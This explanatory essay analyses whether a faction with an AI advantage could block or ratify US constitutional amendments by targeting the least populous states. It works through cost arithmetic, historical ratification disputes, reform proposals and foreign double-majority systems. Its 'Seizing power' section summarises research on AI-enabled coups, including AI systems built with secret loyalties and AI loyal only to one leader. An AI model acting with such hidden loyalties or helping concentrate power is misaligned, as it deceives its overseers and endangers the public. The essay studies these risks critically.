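A faction with a large advantage in AI would have a much better chance of blocking an amendment through the cheapest states than of ratifying one. The argument that it could do either has four premises:

1. The faction can turn its advantage in AI into influence over state legislatures.
2. Influence costs less in some states than in others.
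3. Article V counts every state equally.
4. Opponents will not respond in the same states in time.

If all four premises are true, the faction can win the 13 states it needs to block an amendment, or the 38 it needs to ratify one, for far less than winning over the whole country would cost. Suber worked out the arithmetic behind the third premise in 1987. The evidence for the other three comes from election spending, persuasion experiments and models of vote buying, none of which concerned amendments. The argument is therefore an inference, and it is no better supported than its weakest premise.

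### The four premises

For the first premise, the most direct evidence about a state legislature comes from California. Technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on the state's legislative races in 2026, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026). *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe 2026) reports that at least nine industry-backed Democrats won seats. A faction with better AI could have more money to spend this way and could get more campaign work out of each dollar.

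The money may not have changed any of these results, because donors often support candidates who would have won anyway. Nine is also a small number in a legislature of 120. Even if all nine were senators, they would be fewer than half of the 20 needed to block an amendment in the senate, and they might not vote together.

A faction does not have to win over a whole chamber. If 15 of California's 40 senators already opposed an amendment, five more would be enough to block it. This makes the premise plausible for amendments that already divide legislators. For amendments that most legislators firmly support or oppose, there is little evidence that money or AI would change enough votes.

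The second premise is easier to defend. According to *75% of Americans could have a Democratic governor* (Pantazi, 2026), a combined swing of 5,000 votes in six states, or about 830 per chamber, would have given Democrats six more legislative chambers in the November 2026 elections. But a small number of votes would not have changed control of Wyoming's House, where Republicans had an overwhelming majority.

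But the faction would have to know in advance which districts would be that close. If it knew, the parties would probably know too, and their spending would raise the price. The faction also can't move votes it gains in safe districts to close ones. If texting every voter gains it 0.2% of the vote, as the estimate for the 13 smallest states suggests, it gains 40 votes in a district where 20,000 people vote.

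The premise requires only that prices differ between states. Whatever the prices are, the 13 cheapest states cannot cost more than 26% of the total for all 50, because their average price cannot exceed the overall average. The cheap states need not be small or easy to identify, although uncertainty about which states are cheapest reduces the saving and makes the 4.4% figure a poor guide to where the faction would spend.

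Article V itself establishes the third premise, although people can disagree about which ratifications to count. Justia's *Proposing a Constitutional Amendment* gives the example of the Fourteenth Amendment, which needed 28 states. Ohio and New Jersey ratified it and then withdrew. Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina rejected it, then ratified it after Congress had their governments reconstituted. The secretary of state counted all five, for a total of 29. The total would have been 27 without Ohio and New Jersey, but Congress declared the amendment ratified.

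It is unsettled who would resolve such a dispute today. In *Coleman v. Miller*, the Kansas case of 1939, some justices treated it as a question for Congress. In 1992 the Justice Department argued that Congress has no role and that the Archivist of the United States, who certifies amendments, only counts the ratifications the states send in. A faction with exactly 38 states, one of them disputed, would therefore also need a favourable decision from Congress, the Archivist or the courts. Winning a few more states would avoid the problem, so the third premise holds, but the faction may need more than the minimum.

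The fourth premise is the weakest, but it has some support because many legislatures meet only briefly. If Montana's legislature ratified an amendment near the end of a session, opponents could do nothing there until the next session, even if states can withdraw their ratifications. With enough AI labour, a faction could prepare campaigns in dozens of states before anyone noticed. Blocking is even easier to overlook, because a committee chair can block an amendment by never scheduling a hearing, and then there is no vote to report.

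However, the AI industry quickly met organised opposition in 2026. Sledge reports that Public First started within months of Leading the Future to counter it. By Stan's count, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores in the New York primary, nearly twice the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against him. Bores still lost, but his supporters had found the right race in time to compete in it.

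A race for Congress in New York City attracts far more attention than a state senate race in South Dakota, so opponents might take longer to notice a campaign in the smallest states. But Congress or a convention has to propose an amendment publicly, and every ratification after that alerts opponents, who would also have AI.

If the fourth premise is false, ratifying becomes much harder but blocking only a little harder. In the simplest vote-buying model, a faction whose opponent can make the last offer in any state needs 3.8 times the opponent's budget to ratify an amendment and about 1.3 times to block one.

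### Blocking an amendment

Activists have already proposed amendments that an AI company might want to block. Move to Amend's *Five Constitutional Paths to Democracy Reform* describes five proposals before Congress on money in politics. The group's own proposal, the We the People Amendment, would deny corporations constitutional rights. The Blaze's *18 months to dystopia* prints a draft amendment by the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck that would stop any AI system from becoming a legal person but still allow the use of AI in business, science and defence. No such proposal is close to winning a two-thirds vote in Congress.

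A faction that benefits from current law can block an amendment as long as 13 states don't ratify it. Often it would not have to spend money to get this result. Each party controls at least one legislative chamber in 25 or more states, so an amendment that either party firmly opposes fails without the faction's help. The faction's spending makes a difference only when an amendment has strong support in both parties.

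Such an amendment is easier to imagine about AI than about most subjects. Minnesota legislators from both parties proposed amending the state constitution to deny free-speech rights to AI agents (Bomboy 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*). In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. People who object to a nearby data centre may not want to change the US Constitution, but a national movement against AI could draw support from both parties.

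If that happened, the faction might do better to turn one party against the amendment than to try to hold the 13 cheapest states one by one, because it would then have opposition in 25 or more states at once. It could, for example, persuade the party's national leaders that the other party would benefit. In Kansas, where ratification takes two-thirds of each chamber, the party might not even need a majority. Pantazi reports that Republicans lost their two-thirds majority in the Kansas House, so Democrats there can now block an amendment by voting together.

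The faction would then have to keep its states from ratifying for years. *Coleman v. Miller and the Political Question Doctrine* (Point of Order, 2016) recounts that both houses of the Kansas legislature rejected the Child Labor Amendment in 1925. The state nevertheless ratified it in 1937. In the 2026 election alone, 12 state legislative chambers switched party control.

A faction could make a block more reliable by targeting more than the 13 states it needs. Suppose each targeted state has a 90% chance of refusing until the deadline, the outcomes are independent, and every other state ratifies. If the faction targets exactly 13 states, the chance that all of them refuse is only 25%. If it targets 17, up to four can ratify without breaking the block, and the chance of success rises to 98%. The 17 smallest states together have only 7.4% of Americans. The extra four states would help less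 if a national swing moved many of the targeted states together.

Congress could also weaken a block by choosing state conventions to consider the amendment, because a faction that had won over committee chairs and state senators would then need the support of convention delegates. The National Constitution Center's *The Convention Method for Proposing Amendments* describes conventions as a way to bypass legislatures that might block a necessary amendment. Opponents in a legislature could still refuse to arrange the election of delegates, and it is unclear whether Congress could arrange one itself.

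### Ratifying an amendment

The faction would need 38 states to ratify an amendment, and no party controls close to that many. A committee chair can help block an amendment by doing nothing, but to ratify one the faction would have to win public votes in legislatures run by both parties, including many where the majority had reason to distrust whatever the other side supported.

The saving would also be smaller for ratification than the argument assumes. If the cost of winning a state is proportional to its population, winning the 38 smallest costs about a fifth less than winning states with half of all Americans, while winning the 13 smallest costs only about an eleventh as much. The claim that a faction needs far less than national support is therefore true for blocking an amendment but considerably exaggerated for ratifying one.

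Proposing the amendment removes even this saving, because the House members needed would represent about 66% of Americans. Winning support in all their districts would cost a faction more than winning it in states with half the population. A convention could avoid the House vote, but only if each state had an equal vote there and Congress did not obstruct the result.

A small coalition also leaves little room for error. If the faction targeted only the 38 smallest states and each had an independent 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them did so would be about 2%. If no untargeted state ratified, the faction would have to target 47 states to have a 98% chance of winning at least 38. Those 47 states, all but California, Texas and Florida, hold 72% of Americans. A similar margin would raise the share of Americans needed to block an amendment by only three percentage points.

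States can ratify one after another, so ratification, unlike a block, does not require a faction to hold all the states it needs at the same time. A faction might also choose an amendment that already had wide support and add wording that benefited the faction in ways that were hard to see. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment passed with little effort because most legislators had little reason to oppose it. This is the most plausible way for a faction to ratify an amendment, although it would rely mainly on the amendment's popularity, not on the states that take the fewest people to win. Hidden advantages would also attract attention once lawyers and rival AI systems examined the text.

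If the faction succeeded, its amendment would be very hard to undo. Repealing an amendment takes another amendment, so a faction that had won 38 states could block repeal by keeping 13 of them.

### When state size matters, with three budgets

More powerful AI would make unequal state populations more dangerous, but only up to a point. Suppose winning a state costs $1 per resident, so that Wyoming costs about $589,000 and California $39.4 million, and nobody opposes the faction. The table compares what three budgets would buy with what they would buy if the 50 states had equal populations with the same total, so that each cost $6.8 million.

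| Budget | States won at actual sizes | States won if all were equal | What unequal sizes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 15 | 2 | The faction can block |
| $150 million | 39 | 21 | The faction can ratify |
| $300 million | 48 | 43 | Nothing, since it can ratify either way |

Blocking an amendment costs $15.1 million with actual state populations and would cost $88.7 million if every state had the same population. Ratifying one costs $137.8 million and would cost $259.2 million with equal populations. Unequal populations therefore let a faction do more only if its budget falls between the two costs of blocking or the two costs of ratifying. With either set of populations, a faction with $10 million could not block an amendment, and one with $100 million could block but not ratify.

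Making influence cheaper has the same effect as increasing the budget, so it would first make small states more useful to the faction and then make their size irrelevant. Suppose the faction has $20 million and AI reduces the price everywhere from $1 per resident to 10 cents. It can now buy what would have cost $200 million before. That is enough to ratify an amendment given the states' actual populations, but it would not be enough if every state had the same population. If the price falls to 5 cents, the faction can afford all 50 states, whatever their sizes.

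That assumes AI reduces the whole price. The evidence so far suggests it reduces the cost of producing messages much more than the cost of getting people's attention. For example, few of the Wisconsin voters who received texts from a chatbot replied. If voters' attention or trust stays scarce, the price per resident may remain close to $1, and a faction with $20 million could block an amendment only because some states are small.

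The scarce resource could also be legislators' trust. If each legislator takes the same amount of time to win over, regardless of the district's population, the total time depends on the number of legislators. Holding Texas, where 16 senators can block an amendment, would then take no more time than holding Wyoming. The faction would save time by choosing states with small chambers rather than small populations.

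All these prices also leave out the opponent's spending. If AI makes influence cheap for both sides, the faction's budget matters less than how far it can outspend its rivals. The ratios of 3.8 for ratifying and 1.3 for blocking do not depend on the states' populations.

### Routes that avoid Article V

A faction that wants to change AI policy rarely needs an amendment. Chenoweth reports that President Trump has pushed for a federal framework that would override "cumbersome" state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that much of the industry's election spending is meant to stop state AI rules. One federal statute could block such rules in all 50 states. It would need a majority in each house (in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate) and the president's signature.

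People who want to restrict AI can also use statutes. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Thirteen state legislatures could block an amendment with the same purpose, but they have no power over a bill in Congress. However, 41 senators could keep the bill from a vote as long as the Senate retains the filibuster. The 21 smallest states, with 11.2% of Americans, elect 42 senators. A faction could therefore focus on small states in the Senate too, and it might gain more there because the Senate votes on AI policy far more often than the states vote on amendments.

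A faction could also go through the courts. Companies already argue that some rules on what AI systems produce violate their freedom of speech. If five Supreme Court justices agreed, their ruling would bind every state. The president chooses the justices, and a simple majority of the Senate confirms them. The 26 smallest states, with 17.5% of Americans, elect 52 senators, but those states are too divided by party to act as a group.

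Presidents and federal agencies can act even faster. An essay in Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that amendments have become nearly impossible, so the pressure for change has fallen on other institutions. One result, according to the essay, is that Congress arguably delegates too much of its power to agencies. A faction could try to influence a few officials in one agency instead of thousands of legislators, though a later president could reverse what those officials did.

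*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that the people who design AI systems are already making choices about access and safety that citizens should make in public. "Constitution" is partly a metaphor here, because a legislature can still overrule these choices. Until one does, the companies can make them without involving any public official.

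#### Seizing power

The most extreme route is to ignore the Constitution. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help, and that AI able to do their work would remove this protection. A leader might replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies then adopted. Or a small group might keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

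*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that the few people who controlled superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Both works are about what future AI could make possible, and neither depends on Article V. A faction with that much power would not need to persuade 38 legislatures to ratify an amendment or 13 to block one.

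Winning states legally would therefore appeal most to a faction that was strong enough to influence legislatures but unable or unwilling to ignore them. Even a stronger faction might value a lawful amendment because officials and citizens would be more likely to obey it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not make this argument, which follows from comparing the routes.

### What a block on amendments would add

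*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself lead to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims it would has to explain why the available remedies would fail. Constitutional amendments are one such remedy, so how much a faction gains by blocking them depends on what other remedies its opponents have.

| Route | Who must agree | What could undo it | What a block adds |
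|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Both houses and, usually, the president | A new statute or a court ruling | Little |
| Executive action | The president or an agency | A later president, Congress or the courts | Little |
| Constitutional ruling | Five Supreme Court justices | A later ruling or an amendment | Removes one of the two main remedies |
| Seizing power | Whoever controls enough force | Resistance, or refusal to cooperate | Almost nothing |

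The power to block amendments is most useful to a faction that has won in the Supreme Court, because Congress cannot reverse a constitutional ruling by ordinary law. The Eleventh, Fourteenth, Sixteenth and Twenty-Sixth Amendments each overturned a Supreme Court decision, at least in part. The UnPopulist's *Constitutional Amendments to Stop America’s Authoritarian Turn Are Doable and Necessary* argues that the framers expected later generations to make such corrections. If the Court held that the Constitution protected what AI systems produce, 13 states could stop the rest of the country from overturning the decision by amendment.

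States can block an amendment and still fail to stop the policy it was meant to allow, as the Child Labor Amendment shows. Congress proposed it in 1924 to gain the power to regulate child labour, after the Supreme Court had struck down two federal child labour laws. Only 28 states ratified it, and it needed 36. But Congress restricted child labour again in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, and in 1941 the Court upheld the Act and abandoned its earlier view.

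A faction that wanted lasting protection would therefore need to hold 13 states and keep the Court on its side. The Court would probably be harder to hold, since justices retire and new presidents replace them. Blocking amendments might take almost no effort, because the parties already disagree enough to prevent most of them. For the same reason, the ability to block would add little to the faction's power unless a broad movement for an amendment appeared.

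### Suber's worry about publishing the figures

In 1987 Suber hesitated to publish his research because strategists for causes popular in small states could use it to learn how much power those states had. In 1999 he called this "a little crisis of conscience", and he had the same doubts while preparing the online edition. He decided that nobody could hide the facts forever, and that publishing them would give people in large and small states a chance to understand the problem. But he thought this justified helping the strategists only if people also used the figures to work for a remedy.

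He also warned against assuming that conservatives would always benefit. The power belongs to people in the less populated states, whatever their politics, and rural and urban voters have not always divided as they do now. He wanted to ask small states to "play fair" rather than ask conservatives to help liberals, and he believed that most people in those states would agree. That belief is hard to reconcile with his expectation that small states would not ratify an amendment reducing their power.

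The case for publishing these totals is stronger now than it was in 1987. Suber calculated them by hand, but anyone with a spreadsheet or a chatbot can now do the same in minutes, so keeping them secret would hardly slow down a faction with an advantage in AI. Publishing them can help the faction's opponents, most of whom have fewer resources, see how few states can block an amendment.

A strategist would learn much more from detailed advice about which legislators a faction could win over, and how, than from knowing that the 13 smallest states hold 4.4% of Americans.

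## Rules that add a population requirement

A *population requirement* is a rule that the states approving an amendment must also contain, or win the votes of, a set share of the population. The simplest version would still require 38 states to ratify, but those states would have to contain a majority of Americans. On the July 2025 estimates, this would raise the minimum ratifying share from 40.3% to just over 50%. The minimum blocking share would stay at 4.4%, because any 13 states could still block an amendment. Raising both shares would take a larger change, such as weighting each state's vote by its population.

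### Requiring the 38 states to hold a majority

The 38 smallest states would need 33.1 million more people to reach half the population. Adding California, or both Florida and Michigan, would be enough, but adding Texas alone would not. Adding New York and Pennsylvania would leave the group about 5,000 people short of a majority if the national total included the District of Columbia, but about 340,000 above it if the total did not. The rule would therefore have to specify whom to count and which census or estimate to use.

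This requirement would also let the nine largest states, home to 51.1% of Americans, block an amendment by themselves, which they cannot do today.

*Pack the Union*, the plan to turn Washington's neighbourhoods into states, would apply a population requirement both to the states that ask for a convention and to those that ratify. It leaves open whether those states must hold a majority or a supermajority of the population. Either requirement would stop tiny states from ratifying amendments, but the new states could still block amendments until they merged.

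A South Dakota blogger thought small states would respond to the creation of new states by creating their own. In Dakota Free Press' *Harvard Law Note Proposes 127 New States to Fix Unequal Representation* (2020), the Dakotas, Montana and Wyoming would turn their 198 counties into states. This is unlikely because Congress would have to agree, but a population requirement for ratification alone would not remove the incentive to try.

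### Weighting states' votes by population

If each state's vote counted in proportion to its population and ratification still took three-fourths of the votes, states with 75% of the people could ratify an amendment and states with just over 25% could block one. The 20 most populous states, with 75.9% of the people in the states, could ratify an amendment by themselves. California, Texas and Florida, which together have 27.7%, could block any amendment.

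Liberal Currents suggests the same rule in different words, requiring ratification by states whose populations add up to a set percentage of the national total. The essay also considers letting Congress amend the Constitution by itself with a two-thirds vote in each house, but only if the Senate first stopped giving every state two votes.

Suber favoured a national referendum in 1987 but preferred weighting in 1999. He had grown more sympathetic to Madison's view that representatives should stand between the voters and the law. He wrote that state and federal legislators had not prevented Prohibition but had so far prevented amendments to ban most abortions, ban flag burning and allow school prayer. Weighting would keep the legislators' role and remove the inequality between states.

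### Letting voters decide

In 1987 Suber argued that a referendum would have to replace ratification by legislatures and conventions, because a minority could still use those methods if they remained available. He suggested that an amendment might pass with the support of either 67% of eligible voters or 75% of those who voted. The first threshold is easier to meet than the second only if turnout is above 89%, far higher than in any recent American election.

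He also offered a double test, which would require approval from 75% of voters nationwide and 51% in each of three-fourths of the states. This would still allow a superminority veto, though he believed it would protect small states without allowing one. If just over 49% of voters in each of the 13 smallest states voted no, the amendment would fail even if all other voters in the country voted yes. With equal turnout everywhere, those opponents would be 2.2% of all voters.

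Such a result is very unlikely, since opinion in the small states would have to differ greatly from opinion everywhere else. The double test would mainly make ratification harder, because an amendment would need 75% support nationally as well as majorities in 38 states.

In 1913, Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin proposed an easier double test, which would have required a majority of voters nationwide and majorities in more than half the states. His proposal died in committee. Former senator Russ Feingold, also of Wisconsin, and the lawyer Peter Prindiville revive the idea in a book excerpt published by The Progressive. They would have a bipartisan commission work out the details, including how many states must approve, and would make it easier for Congress to propose amendments. As one safeguard, they suggest requiring two successive Congresses to approve each proposal.

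The table compares these designs. The first two columns of figures count everyone in a state as agreeing with its decision. The last two count voters, assuming equal turnout and bare majorities in the states each side needs to win.

| Rule | Ratify: people in the states | Block: people in the states | Ratify: voters | Block: voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 states (present rule) | 40.3% | 4.4% | 20.2% | 2.2% |
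| 38 states with a majority of Americans | 50% | 4.4% | 25% | 2.2% |
| Three-fourths of votes, weighted by population | 75% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Referendum: majority nationwide and in 26 states | – | – | 50% | 8% |
| Referendum: 75% nationwide | – | – | 75% | 25% |
| Referendum: Suber's double test | – | – | 75% | 2.2% |

The voter columns show that any rule that works through states could let an amendment pass without the support of most voters. If the 38 ratifying states had to hold a majority of Americans, a quarter of voters could still be enough, with bare majorities in those states and no support elsewhere. Weighting states by population would still let 37.5% of voters carry an amendment. Only the referendums guarantee that most of those who vote are in favour.

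### Rules in use elsewhere

#### The European Union

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws. A law usually needs the votes of 55% of the members (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, much as a state can block a US amendment by doing nothing.

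Thirteen members can therefore block a law. The 13 smallest, from Malta to Bulgaria, have about 43 million of the EU's 450 million people, or just under 10%. Four or more members can also block a law if they have more than 35% of the population. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain that the four-member minimum makes it harder for a few large states to stop proposals together. Germany and France have almost 34% of the population between them, according to EPLO's *Seven Steps for Comprehending the European Union*, so they would need two more members that together have a little over 1%.

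The four-member minimum also means that 24 members can pass a law without representing 65% of the population. If only Germany, France and Italy opposed a law, the other 24 could pass it while representing about 53%.

When a proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the Council needs 20 of the 27 members to approve it, close to the three-fourths of states that Article V requires. Eight members can then block it, and a population requirement does not stop the eight smallest from doing so, though they have only about 14 million people, or 3.2% of the EU's population.

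If Article V copied the Council's ordinary rule, ratification would take 28 states with 65% of Americans. Blocking would take either 23 states or states with more than 35% of Americans. The smallest share that could block would be 13.5%, the share living in the 23 smallest states. The minimum shares for ratifying and blocking would both be higher than they are now. Without the population requirement, the lower number of states would let a smaller minority ratify than now.

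The Council uses this rule for ordinary laws, which limits the comparison. Changing the EU's founding treaties requires the agreement of every member state, so Malta, with about 0.1% of the EU's population, can block a change.

#### Switzerland and Australia

Switzerland and Australia use double majorities for constitutional amendments. Under Article 142 of the *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation*, an amendment needs a majority of those who vote and a majority of the cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states. Twenty cantons have one vote and six have half a vote, for a total of 23, so cantons with 11.5 votes can block an amendment. The least populous group of cantons with that many votes has about 1.6 million people, or 17% of the country. Half the voters there, about 9% of all Swiss voters, could block an amendment.

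In Australia, a constitutional amendment needs a majority nationwide and majorities in at least four of the six states. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Double majority factsheet* (2023), people in the territories count only towards the national majority. Any three states can block an amendment, and the three least populous, Tasmania, South Australia and Western Australia, have about 5.5 million of the country's 27.6 million people, or 20%. Half the voters in those states are about 10% of the national total.

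| System | Smallest group that can block | Share of the population | Half the voters there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article V | 13 of 50 states | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| EU Council, ordinary rule | 13 of 27 members | Just under 10% | – |
| EU Council, 72% rule | 8 of 27 members | 3.2% | – |
| Switzerland | Cantons with 11.5 of 23 votes | 17% | 9% |
| Australia | 3 of 6 states | 20% | 10% |

The Swiss and Australian blocking shares are higher mainly because neither country requires approval from three-fourths of its cantons or states. If 26 states were enough to ratify a US amendment, the minimum blocking share would be 16.1%, close to Switzerland's 17%.

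These rules sometimes override a national majority. In 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters supported an initiative to make companies liable for human rights and environmental abuses abroad, but most cantons rejected it. Swissinfo's *Switzerland is not unique in its double majority system* reports that this had happened to only one earlier popular initiative, in 1955. Swissinfo reports elsewhere that it has also happened to amendments proposed by parliament, including one on family policy that won 54.3% of the vote in 2013. One suggested reform would let an initiative pass without a majority of cantons if more than 55% of voters supported it, but neither the 2020 nor the 2013 proposal had that much support.

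Swissinfo estimates that Australia's state requirement defeats about one proposal in ten. Tasmania, the smallest state, has had the lowest Yes vote in more than half of all referendums, according to The Tally Room, an Australian elections website. But Tasmania can block an amendment only if two other states also vote No.

### The case for equal state votes

A majority of the population can live in a few regions whose interests differ from everyone else's. With votes weighted by population, 20 states could adopt an amendment on river water or federal land even if the other 30 all opposed it. Residents of those 30 states would have no second chamber to appeal to, and no later election could easily reverse the change, since repeal would take another amendment. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned the Philadelphia Convention that large states might "crush the small ones", and people in sparsely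 populated states could reasonably fear the same.

Madison answered that large states had little in common except their size. This is still a good answer, since California and Texas rarely want the same constitutional changes. The same reasoning weakens the fear that the 13 smallest states will block amendments together, because small states do not often agree either.

Equal votes were also part of a bargain. Before 1789 each state could veto any change to the Articles of Confederation, and the small states gave up that veto when they accepted a threshold of three-fourths. Luther Martin of Maryland argued that the states were equal parties to a contract. Later scholarship summarised by Georgetown Law describes the guarantee of equal votes in the Senate as a compromise needed to bring small states into the Union. Later states joined under the same rules, and their people could object that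 changing the terms now would be unfair.

The bargain explains why the rule was adopted, but it is a weaker reason to keep the rule forever. James Wilson of Pennsylvania asked the Convention whether it was forming a government for men or for "the imaginary beings called states". The bargain's effect has also changed as population gaps have widened. In 1790 Virginia had nearly 12 times as many people as Delaware, while California now has 67 times as many as Wyoming. In Switzerland, Zurich had eight times as many people as Appenzell Inner Rhodes in 1850, by Swissinfo's figures, and about 40 times as many in 2020.

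The most persuasive defence of requiring agreement across regions is that consent from many separate places is valuable in itself. A bare national majority might reflect overwhelming support in a few cities and opposition almost everywhere else. Such agreement shows that an amendment is acceptable to people in different circumstances, and may make the losers more willing to live with it. The Swiss adopted their double majority after the Catholic cantons lost a civil war in 1847. Without it, those cantons would have expected the victors to outvote them on every constitutional question.

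Extra weight for small units is also common in federations. Linder and Mueller (2021), in *Comparative Perspectives*, cite a list of six defining features of a federation, including equal or favourably weighted representation for unequal units and a decisive role for the units in amending the constitution. By this standard, weighting votes strictly by population would make the United States less federal.

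These arguments are strong objections to weighting and to a single national referendum. They are much weaker objections to requiring that the 38 ratifying states contain a majority of Americans, because an amendment would still need broad geographical consent. Valuing regional agreement doesn't require letting states with 40.3% of the people overrule the rest.

### Whether separate states are harder to capture

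Equal state votes might also protect the Constitution by forcing a faction to win in many places at once. We can test this with the hurdle factor, which is how many times its opponent's budget a side needs to win if the opponent makes the last offer. The table shows the hurdle factor for votes by the public, again assuming that people follow whichever side spends more on them.

| Rule | Budget needed to ratify | Budget needed to block |
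|---|---|---|
| Simple majority nationwide | 2 times the opponent's | 2 times |
| 75% nationwide | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| Majorities in 38 of 50 states | 7.7 times | 2.6 times |

To ratify through 38 states, a faction must keep its opponent from winning half the voters in 13 states. This takes two-thirteenths of the opponent's budget in each of the 50 states, or 7.7 times that budget in total. To block, the faction must keep supporters from winning half the voters in 38 states, which takes 2.6 times their budget. By this measure, separate states are harder to capture than a single electorate, whether the aim is to ratify or to block.

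The advantage can disappear if nobody contests the vote. Suppose the states have equal populations and 60% of voters nationwide support an amendment. Eight states oppose it, five support it with 52% of the vote, and the other 37 support it by larger margins. A faction would have to change the minds of 10% of all voters to defeat the amendment in a national majority vote. Under the 38-state rule, the faction would have to persuade only 2% of voters in the five close states, or 0.2% of voters nationwide.

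Dividing the decision among states therefore protects best against a faction when its opponents can respond wherever it spends. It offers little protection against a quiet campaign to block an amendment, whether the faction's advantage comes from money or AI.

Campaign spending could sway a national referendum. Linder and Mueller report that in Switzerland and the American states, one side sometimes outspends the other by 20 or even 50 to one, and the higher-spending side often wins. Money has less effect on issues that voters know from experience, and more on close votes about complex or abstract questions. A technical change to the Constitution could easily be such a question. The Progressive notes that special interests often pay for the constitutional amendments on California's ballot, although reformers introduced citizens' initiatives to guard against those interests.

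### Why small states would have to agree

Amending Article V through its own process requires ratification by 38 states. Weighting votes by population would reduce the power of the 33 states with fewer people than the average state. Even if all 17 larger states ratified the change, 21 of the smaller ones would have to vote to reduce their own power, and any 13 of them could block it.

The Independence Institute's *No, a Convention of States Could Not Change the “One State/One Vote”* uses similar arithmetic to reassure rural states about a convention. Even if a majority (26 states) could change the convention's voting rule, at least nine smaller states would have to vote against their own interest, which the institute thinks would never happen. Ratification would require more than twice as many smaller states to do so.

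Requiring the 38 ratifying states to hold a majority of the population would let small states keep their power to block amendments. They would lose only the power to ratify amendments without a population majority, which they have never used. The requirement would not have delayed any amendment from the Eleventh to the Twenty-Seventh, so it might be easier to adopt but would change little in practice. Reducing small states' power to block would probably make more difference, but they have more reason to refuse it.

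In 1987 Suber pointed out that groups have given up exclusive power before, as when men voted to give women the vote. But by 1920 women could already vote in many states, so legislators there had to answer to them, whereas a Wyoming legislator does not have to answer to Californians. The Swiss face the same obstacle. Reform there would need the cantons' approval, and Swissinfo concludes that most cantons would never accept a change that weakened their position.

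### Whether Article V can amend itself

Some philosophers have doubted that an amending rule can change itself. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, argued in 1969 that this is logically impossible. If Article V authorises a new rule that replaces it, the new rule gets its authority from a rule it contradicts, much as if the conclusion of a proof denied one of its premises.

Suber replies that something logically impossible can still be legally possible. The amending clauses of 48 state constitutions had already been used to amend themselves without challenge. The contradiction also seems to disappear if the two rules apply at different times, since the old rule can govern until the new one takes effect. The main legal question is what the text forbids, and Article V's exceptions do not cover the states' equal votes on ratification. Richard Albert goes further in *America's Amoral Constitution*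 and argues that no rule in the US Constitution is beyond amendment.

Politicians have assumed that Article V can be amended. In *Proposed Amendment of Article V*, Charles Black (1963) attacked a plan to give state legislatures more power. The plan would have required Congress to submit any amendment that two-thirds of the legislatures requested, and Congress could no longer have chosen ratification by conventions. Today, it would let the legislatures of the 38 smallest states propose and ratify an amendment without a convention or any votes from the 12 largest states.

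A new ratification rule cannot authorise its own adoption. In 1869 Senator Garrett Davis of Kentucky proposed letting voters ratify amendments by referendum, and his wording would have let them ratify the proposal itself the same way. But a referendum would have had no authority to ratify anything until the proposal had been adopted. In 1873 Representative Charles Porter of Virginia proposed a similar change but left its adoption to the existing process.

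The remaining option is to bypass Article V. The law professor Akhil Amar argues that the people keep a right to change their government that no written procedure can take away. Liberal Currents uses this argument to suggest a national referendum, for which Congress would informally set the date and threshold. The Constitution took effect without the unanimous consent that the Articles of Confederation required.

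Most lawyers reject this route. In a 1956 decision quoted in *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, the Supreme Court wrote that nothing new can enter the Constitution "except through the amendatory process". Liberal Currents also concedes that nobody has agreed on who may call the referendum, who may vote or how large a majority it needs. Without such an agreement, Americans could disagree about which constitution was in force.
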